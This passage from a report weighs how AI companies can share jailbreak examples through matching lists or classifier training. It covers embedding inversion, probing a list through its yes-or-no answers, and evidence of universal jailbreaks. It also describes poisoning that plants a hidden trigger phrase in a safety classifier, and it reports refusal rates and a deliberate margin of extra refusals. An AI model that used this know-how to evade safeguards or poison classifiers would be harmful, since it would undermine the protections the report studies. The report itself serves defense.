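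Deleting an entry from the central list doesn't delete the copies members have made. In the antivirus experiment, each company that had copied the false verdict would have had to correct its own software. A jailbreak exchange should therefore notify members when it withdraws an entry and ask them to confirm that they have removed it. The notice should also give the reason for the withdrawal, so that members can reverse any penalties that followed from a match.

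Expiry limits the damage from bad entries that nobody notices. An entry might lapse after 90 days unless a member retests it and finds it still works. This suits jailbreaks, which can stop working after a model update. Retesting should include weaker models, where old prompts may still succeed. An entry's contributor shouldn't be the only one allowed to renew it.

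## What can a list reveal to those who hold or query it?

Anyone with a copy of a jailbreak list may be able to read working attacks from it, and anyone who can query the list can find out which attacks it lacks. Operators can reduce both risks by showing members less. But members need the full prompts to retest entries and catch planted ones, and at least a fingerprint to recognise an attack in their own traffic.

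A leak from an abuse-image list mainly threatens the privacy of the people in the pictures, whereas a leaked jailbreak list would give attackers tools to use. Even if the company that reported an attack has fixed it by then, it may still work on other companies' models.

### Rebuilding pictures from their fingerprints

Sharing fingerprints instead of the items themselves can still reveal something about the items. Researchers have recovered rough versions of pictures from their PhotoDNA fingerprints, although Microsoft says a fingerprint is "not reversible, and therefore cannot be used to recreate an image". Nobody can recover the exact picture, because the fingerprint discards most of it.

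In *Inverting PhotoDNA* (2021), Athalye trained a neural network to reconstruct pictures from their fingerprints, using a leaked program to compute the fingerprints for training. The network produced pictures 100 pixels square in which faces and body shapes were visible. It worked best when the training pictures resembled the one being reconstructed. Athalye picked the most successful examples by hand and acknowledges that results on random pictures were less reliable.

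*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) examines Take It Down, NCMEC's service for removing sexual pictures of people under 18. The user's device computes a PDQ fingerprint of the picture and sends only the fingerprint. The site assured users that nobody could recreate a picture from it. The researchers trained models to invert four kinds of fingerprint, using 1,000 celebrity portraits and about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. They report that the rebuilt faces showed features such as hair length and face shape.

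They measured the results by computing new fingerprints for the original and rebuilt pictures and counting the bits that matched. The table gives the averages.

| Fingerprint inverted | Agreement measured with aHash | With PDQ | With NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| aHash | 96% | 58% | 68% |
| PDQ | 66% | 55% | 60% |
| NeuralHash | 71% | 53% | 73% |
| PhotoDNA | 87% | 61% | 74% |

These scores look better than they are because two unrelated codes agree on about half their bits by chance. A score of 55% is barely better than a guess, and Hawkes and colleagues are wrong to argue that even 50% means they recovered half of the picture's features. Portraits also resemble one another, so a fairer test would compare each rebuilt face with somebody else's portrait as well.

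Madden and colleagues had less success inverting fingerprints. Their attempts failed on varied photographs and partly worked only for PhotoDNA, on handwritten digits and faces, where all the pictures share a layout. Even then, nobody could have recognised a person from the rebuilt face. Randomly flipping 10% of a fingerprint's bits made the reconstructions even worse. The researchers conclude that these fingerprints protect privacy well enough.

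That conclusion now overstates how well PhotoDNA fingerprints conceal the original pictures. Deryck and colleagues used their knowledge of the function's mathematics to recover rough shapes from fingerprints, as well as to evade detection and forge matches. Colour cannot be recovered, because the fingerprint depends only on the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values. So a PhotoDNA fingerprint can reveal roughly what a picture shows, but there is little evidence that it reveals who is in it.

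### Recovering text from embeddings

Text embeddings can reveal much more, including exact wording. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, cite a 2023 system that, at its best, recovered 92% of 32-token texts (about 24 words each) exactly. They adapted the system to newer commercial embedding models and tested it on 800 texts of each type, each 60 to 80 characters long, or about a dozen words. The table shows how many texts it recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization.

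| Type of text | OpenAI's model | Mistral's model | GTR-base (older open model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related requests | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General requests | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The same requests, reworded | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The two studies used different texts and search settings, so the lower rates don't show that newer embedding models are safer. Many of the inexact results were also close to the original. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that the health requests may have been easier because they repeat stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of".

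The attacker in this study had a stolen embedding and could query the model that made it. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, but the trained attack could then be reused on any number of embeddings from that model. Other attacks avoid most of this preparation. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents one that needs no separate training for each embedding model. It recovers a text's meaning more reliably than its exact words, but on emails from the energy company Enron it recovered sensitive information at a rate above 80% for every model tested.

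Keeping the embedding model secret would help against outsiders. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every inversion attack it surveys requires either access to the model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. But members who match prompts themselves need the model, so a dishonest member already has everything these attacks require.

None of these studies tried to recover jailbreaks, which are usually far longer than the texts tested. An embedding has the same number of values however long the text is, so exact recovery is probably much harder for jailbreaks. But reworded jailbreaks often still work, so even an approximate copy could be useful to an attacker. Splitting long prompts into short passages to improve matching also makes each passage easier to recover.

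The risk may be greater for users. Many ordinary prompts are about as short as the texts in Elaasar and Lopes's test, and some concern the user's health. A company that sent embeddings of its users' prompts to an outside service could reveal almost as much as if it had sent the text.

Cryptographic hashes avoid this problem, since nobody can recover a long, unknown prompt from its hash. However, anyone who has a list of hashes can hash a jailbreak they already know and check whether it is listed.

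### What a yes or no gives away

Suppose an attacker has ten jailbreaks that work on one company's model. If the attacker learns that a shared list contains seven of them, even without reading its entries, they can save the other three for use elsewhere. Those three could still fail if another company's classifier catches them or its model refuses.

A member with its own copy of the fingerprints can run such tests without anyone noticing, whereas a central query service can at least record them. Microsoft runs such a service for PhotoDNA and gives companies access only after vetting them, according to its *PhotoDNA FAQ*.

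Query limits work much less well against an AI company than against an individual. A member that checks a billion prompts a day could add 5,000 test prompts and increase its traffic by only 0.0005%. The operators would have to look for suspicious patterns instead, such as a long series of slight variations on one prompt.

Database operators should also leave similarity scores and labels out of their answers to queries. A similarity score would show an attacker whether each change to a prompt moved it closer to an entry. A dishonest member could learn from the labels which competitor's model has a weakness.

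If a company tells ordinary users that a shared entry blocked their prompt, they can appeal, but an attacker can use the same notice to check whether a prompt matches an entry. The company could instead show one message for every blocked prompt, whether the list or a classifier caught it, and still offer an appeal.

Even a total count of matches can reveal whether a particular prompt is on a list. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2022) studies how an attacker can make such inferences in systems that tell two organisations only how many items their lists have in common. In the simplest case, a member submits 100 prompts and learns that 12 match. If it adds one more prompt and the total rises to 13, the new prompt is on the list.

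### Comparing items without showing them

Private matching lets a company check a prompt against a list without showing the prompt to the list's operators or seeing the entries. The closest working example is SecureDNA, which checks orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes a design that keeps both the orders and the list secret.

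*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) sets out the steps. Applied to jailbreaks, they would be:

1. The operators use a secret key to turn every listed prompt into a code. The database stores only the codes, and several separate servers each hold a share of the key.
2. A company turns a user's prompt into a number and disguises it with a random number, which it keeps to itself.
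3. It sends the disguised number to the key servers. They apply their shares of the key without learning what the prompt was.
4. The company combines their replies and removes the disguise. It now has the code that the key would have produced from the prompt directly.
5. It sends this code to the database, which answers yes or no.

The company can remove the disguise because the order of the two operations doesn't matter. If $x$ is the number made from the prompt, $r$ is the company's random number and $k$ is the key, then

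$$(x^r)^k = (x^k)^r.$$

The company knows $r$, so it can undo the effect of $r$ and keep $x^k$. The calculation uses arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out $k$ from the results. Someone who stole the database couldn't test guesses against it without help from the key servers.

Google uses a variation in which the user's device makes the final comparison, so Google doesn't learn the answer. According to Google's *Private Set Membership*, the device sends an encrypted request for one small section of the coded list, so Google can't tell which section was requested.

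Some services save work by skipping that encryption. The user sends the first part of a fingerprint unencrypted, and the service searches only the entries that begin the same way, as *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) explains. Even a partial fingerprint can be revealing. M3AAWG's *Protocols checking compromised credentials* describes a talk on services that check whether a password has leaked. According to the talk, the information these services reveal could make remote password guessing up to 12 times as effective.

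With private matching, the company making the query still sees the answer, so a dishonest member can look for attacks that aren't on the list. Private matching also makes such a member harder to catch. The operators can count a member's queries but can't read them, so they would miss a series of slightly different prompts that might reveal an attacker.

Kulshrestha and Mayer (2021), in *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, designed image-matching protocols that can protect the list and hide matches from users. Hiding matches would stop users from testing what is on the list, and it suits a system that reports matches to someone else. But a company that wants to block a jailbreak has to know that it matched.

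### The cost of matching reworded prompts privately

The SecureDNA steps find only identical items, because the secret key turns two slightly different prompts into unrelated codes. Private checks for similar items can be practical for passwords. Pal, Islam and colleagues built a service, described in *Might I Get Pwned*, that also recognises passwords similar to leaked ones, and deployed it with the internet company Cloudflare. Its response time was close to that of existing services. But people can reword a 400-word prompt in far more ways than they are likely to vary a short password.

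For embeddings, the two sides would have to compare distances privately. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains that most recent methods have two stages. The first gives each item a coarse label, so that close items always get the same label. The second checks exact distances only between items with the same label, which avoids comparing every pair.

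*Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports performance measured on one large server with a simulated fast network. The table gives the results for items made of 64 numbers each, at the smallest distance threshold tested.

| Items on each side | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.43 seconds | 106 MB |
| 262,144 | 110 seconds | 6.8 GB |

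At the larger size, a billion prompts would need about 3,800 batches, which would take one such server almost five days and exchange 26 terabytes of data. Five servers could therefore just about keep up with a day's traffic. However, OpenAI's embeddings in the inversion study have 1,536 numbers, 24 times as many. If processing time rose in proportion, the company would need more than 100 servers, which would be expensive but possible for a large provider.

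The method's conditions are a bigger obstacle than the resources it needs. Hao and colleagues require the items on each side to lie clearly apart on all 64 numbers, a condition they call "not entirely realistic". Similar jailbreaks would almost certainly fail it. Yang and colleagues need each item to stand apart on only one number, but lightly reworded copies of the same prompt may not meet even that condition. A company could group near-identical prompts first, though it would then have to decide which differences to ignore.

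Hao and colleagues also assume that both sides follow the procedure, even if they try to learn what they can from it. When two items match, one side receives the other's item, so a dishonest member on that side would get the embedding of a listed jailbreak and could try to recover the text.

### What a dishonest member could learn

The four ways of sharing a list protect different things.

| Arrangement | What a dishonest member learns about entries | Can it find unlisted attacks? | Do the operators see users' prompts? |
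|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompts | Everything, ready to use | Yes, without anyone noticing | No |
| Fingerprints | Possibly part of the text from embeddings; from cryptographic hashes, only whether a guess is correct | Yes, without anyone noticing | No |
| Central query service | Only the answers | Yes, but the operators can read its queries | Yes, or fingerprints of them |
| Private matching | The answers and, in some designs, the embedding of a matching entry | Yes, and the operators can only count its queries | No |

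Sharing full prompts makes sense for a small group such as the Frontier Model Forum. Its members have their own researchers who can find jailbreaks, and they need the text to test their models. Switching to embeddings would make checking harder without reliably keeping the entries secret. The operators could put a few unique decoy entries in each member's copy, which would show whose copy had leaked.

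A larger exchange has more reason to use a central query service, because one careless or dishonest member could otherwise leak the whole list. To protect users' privacy, a company could send only prompts its own systems have already flagged as suspicious. That would also make probing easier to spot, since 5,000 test prompts would no longer be hidden among a billion others.

Private matching is most useful when companies can't let the operators see their users' prompts. For now, it works better on exact copies of known jailbreaks than on reworded ones. Members also couldn't inspect the entries, so they would have to rely on trusted reviewers and on proofs of who approved the list, like those Scheffler and colleagues designed.

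## Is it better to match shared examples or to train classifiers on them?

Trained classifiers catch far more reworded jailbreaks than matching does, but with matching, a company can add or delete a list entry in minutes and see exactly what that entry blocks. Poisoned examples can also do more damage in a classifier, because the classifier generalises from them too.

Members of an exchange can use the same examples for matching and for training classifiers, as long as they share full prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to pool jailbreak data routinely, much as developers of self-driving cars share crash data. Their proposed clearinghouse would host shared datasets for training classifiers.

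### From one example to a new classifier

*Rapid response* is a way of retraining a classifier soon after a new jailbreak appears:

1. The company discovers a jailbreak that got past its classifier, often after the model has already given a harmful answer.
2. A language model writes many variants that use the same trick for other harmful requests.
3. The company mixes the variants with harmless conversations and trains the classifier further on the mixture.
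4. It adjusts the classifier's cut-off, checks how many harmless prompts the new version refuses, and puts it into service.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this on six jailbreak strategies. They protected GPT-4o and two small open models with Llama Guard 2, a classifier that checks each prompt before it reaches the model. For each strategy, they made 1,000 attempts to generate variants. They then tested the retrained classifier on new prompts using the same strategies, and on modified strategies that were not in its training data.

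After the classifier had learned from one example of each strategy, the attacks' success rate fell by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the modified ones. Across both tests, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the classifier learned from the original examples alone, and about 1.3% of the time when it also learned from the variants.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to catch each example and its variants, much like the keyword tests in 0DIN's signatures. With one example per strategy, these patterns cut the attack success rate more than 15-fold on the same strategies but did considerably worse on modified ones. A simple filter trained on embeddings had the same weakness. This suggests that matching can work well against attackers who reuse known strategies, while training helps most when they modify them.

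Every method made the system refuse more harmless prompts, though the increase was very small for the retrained classifier. That part of the test was somewhat easy because the harmless prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to that collection.

They also didn't test attackers who knew about the retraining and designed new attacks to evade it. Rapid response can't prevent the first harmful answer, which matters if a single answer is enough to cause a disaster. Sharing examples helps, because a jailbreak may first succeed at another company.

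### Keeping a classifier up to date

Classifiers become less accurate as jailbreaks change, but regular retraining can prevent much of the decline. Piet and colleagues retrained their classifier every week on its own judgements of recent prompts, without any new human labels. At a setting that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%.

The method works when jailbreaks change gradually. If the classifier labels a completely new kind of attack as harmless, it then trains on that mistake. A confirmed example from another company could correct the error.

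### Classifiers on deployed models

Anthropic has published the most detailed results from a live service. It trains its "constitutional classifiers" on artificial conversations generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. In tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early version refused an extra 0.38% of conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

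*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation. A very small classifier, called a probe, reads the model's internal calculations as it answers. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. If the previous generation used about as much computing power as the version measured in 2025, the new system adds less than 1% to the computing power needed to run the model.

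In a month-long trial on live traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that the previous generation flagged 0.073% on live traffic, so most of the progress was in lowering the cost of running the system. The earlier figure of 0.38% is a weaker baseline because it came from only 5,000 conversations. At a billion prompts a day, a rate of 0.05% would still mean 500,000 refusals, though some would be correct.

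Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the new system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. None found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. If they had found weaknesses at the same rate as testers of the previous generation, they would have found about four, so the result is encouraging but could be partly luck. Experts outside the main testing programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

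These results show how effective trained classifiers can be, but not how much of their effectiveness comes from examples of real attacks, let alone from examples that other companies supplied.

### The safety margin

A classifier scores each request, and the company chooses the score at which it blocks a request. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately chose a setting that also blocks some requests it believes are harmless. It calls these extra refusals a "safety margin" and made the margin larger than for any earlier model.

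Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk, with legitimate uses | Testing a client's defenses by attacking them | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk, with some potential for misuse | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
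| Benign | Debugging | Allow, apart from some false positives |

The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks. If an attacker makes a request look slightly safer than it is, the request may still fall on the blocked side. A request that does get through may only be from the low-risk group. Anthropic considers the bypass reported by Amazon's researchers in June 2026 a minor case of this kind, because several less capable models could find the same software flaws.

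A list operator can create a similar margin by loosening the matching threshold, but it would cover prompts worded like known attacks, while a classifier's margin can cover a dangerous subject, including requests that resemble no known attack.

Refusals can make a model much less useful to its users. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions in independent testing. When the testers counted refusals as wrong answers, the score fell to 56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

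### Do known defenses spread between companies?

FAR.AI's leaderboard can show whether companies adopt defenses that others have already shown to work. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. They tested each company's leading model with 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester.

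The requests covered five fields of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one field. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per field, and continued only with those that worked on at least half.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
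|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as real prices. Finding nothing in 1,000 random tries also leaves room for rare successes. If three combinations in every 1,000 worked, the chance of missing them all would be

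$$(1-0.003)^{1000} \approx 5\%.$$

The researchers left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which tend to work better against well-defended models. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, someone has found a universal jailbreak that gets GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI concludes that every weakness it found belongs to a class of attack that already has a defense. Anthropic deployed its classifiers in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defenses that July. A year later, two of the four models could still be jailbroken for under $300 each.

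Google takes part in the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, so access to shared examples evidently wasn't enough to protect Gemini. Google may not have received the relevant examples, may not have trained on them, or may have been unwilling to refuse more harmless requests. FAR.AI's cost estimates don't account for such refusals, and FAR.AI tested Fable 5 while Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology questions.

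Updating a model doesn't reliably close the gaps either. Ten of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four fields.

To press lagging companies to improve, FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if none of the listed techniques, alone or in combination, reliably gets dangerous help in the five fields. The standard requires only protection that several leading developers already provide. FAR.AI recommends several layers of defense, including filters on prompts and answers and monitoring of the model's reasoning. It also suggests turning new jailbreaks into reusable templates for future tests, which would be a good use for a shared collection.

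The research organisation GovAI has made a parallel proposal for biology in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The paper observes that developers have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models.

### How attackers get past classifiers

How well a classifier protects a model depends heavily on the type of attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested ready-made filters against attackers who could try repeatedly. One filter cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 100% to zero but didn't reduce that of a second family, which was 94–96% with the filter and 91–95% without it. Another filter also stopped the first family completely, but the second still succeeded 60–72% of the time.

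Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that had evaded Anthropic's earlier classifiers, and Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. However, Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so companies shouldn't rely on it.

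### Poisoned training examples

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed that a few bad submissions can corrupt a classifier through rapid response. They report that Anthropic uses rapid response in its safeguards, but they tested the attack on Llama Guard 4, an open classifier.

The attacker could submit jailbreaks for the company to learn from, but couldn't alter the harmless training data or the labels. Each submission was a working jailbreak, so it would pass a check that only tested whether it worked. The attack exploited the step in which a language model writes variants. Eighteen submissions were enough to corrupt 1% of the 6,000 training examples.

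| Attacker's aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Block harmless multiple-choice questions | 100% blocked |
| Block harmless questions about professional law | 98% blocked |
| Block harmless questions that mention ChatGPT | 95–98% blocked |
| Get harmful requests through by adding a chosen phrase | 96% missed |

A false entry on a list blocks only text that resembles it, but here 18 submissions made a classifier block an entire format, including multiple-choice questions from a different test. Someone could use the same attack to block questions about a competitor's product.

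Testing on harmless traffic should expose many attacks of this kind. When Huang and colleagues targeted particular subjects, the classifier also blocked an average of 4.7% of harmless questions on other subjects, which a company would notice. The attack was harder to spot when the attacker knew which harmless conversations the company trained on, so a company can make detection easier by keeping that data private.

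The hidden phrase is more dangerous because it causes no false alarms. The classifier appears to work normally until somebody uses the phrase, and a tester is unlikely to guess it.

Collecting more examples may not make a classifier harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. Its experiments involved training language models to answer harmful requests, so the result may not fully apply to classifiers. If it does, a large exchange with many contributors would be easier to poison than a small one.

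Huang and colleagues tried two defenses, one of which was a language model that inspected each submission before the variant-writing step. It missed about 10% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 poisoned submissions to get 18 through, and so many rejections should attract attention.

The other defense was to write the variants with a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input. This reduced false alarms on law questions from 98% to zero. The attacks were fixed and handwritten, and the researchers warn that an attacker who adapted to either defense would probably do better. Skipping the variants would still leave the classifier vulnerable, because planting bad examples directly in the training data also worked.

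### How the two approaches compare

| | Matching | Training a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes after approval | Days or weeks, including tests |
| Coverage | Copies and light edits, and some rewrites with embeddings | Many rewrites and some new attacks |
| False positives | Few with strict matching, many with a loose threshold | Depends on the cut-off, and can affect whole subjects |
| Explanation | Reviewers can see which entry matched | Usually only a score |
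| Removing a bad example | Delete the entry | Retrain without it |
| Running cost | Very low for hashes | Higher, but falling quickly |

Speed is the best reason to keep matching shared examples. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 with a retrained classifier 19 days after the US government's order of June 12, although it spent some of that time reviewing the evidence with officials. A company that matched prompts against a shared list could have blocked exact copies of the reported prompts on the first day.

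Training classifiers on shared examples clearly gives better coverage than matching them. Coverage matters more against a determined attacker, who can reword a prompt in less time than it takes to approve a new database entry.

A match is much easier to explain than a classifier's score, because a reviewer can compare the blocked prompt with the entry it matched. This mainly benefits reviewers, since showing entries to blocked users would also help attackers.

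Bad examples are much harder to remove from a classifier than from a matching database. Deleting them from the training data doesn't change a classifier that has already learned from them, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which hidden flaws survived further training. The company has to go back to a version from before the bad examples arrived and retrain from there, so it needs to keep old versions and a record of which examples went into each. Even ordinary corrections can take weeks, as when Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it to reduce false positives.

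Companies can get most of the benefits of both matching and training by using them in sequence. When a new jailbreak arrives, a company can block close copies at once and hold the example back from training while members check it. If the example is bad, deleting the entry undoes the damage. If it is genuine, the company can train on it and retire the entry once the classifier reliably catches the jailbreak and its variants.

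The company should keep some examples out of training and use them to test each new version of the classifier. A bad example in the test set can distort the score, but it can't change what the classifier blocks.
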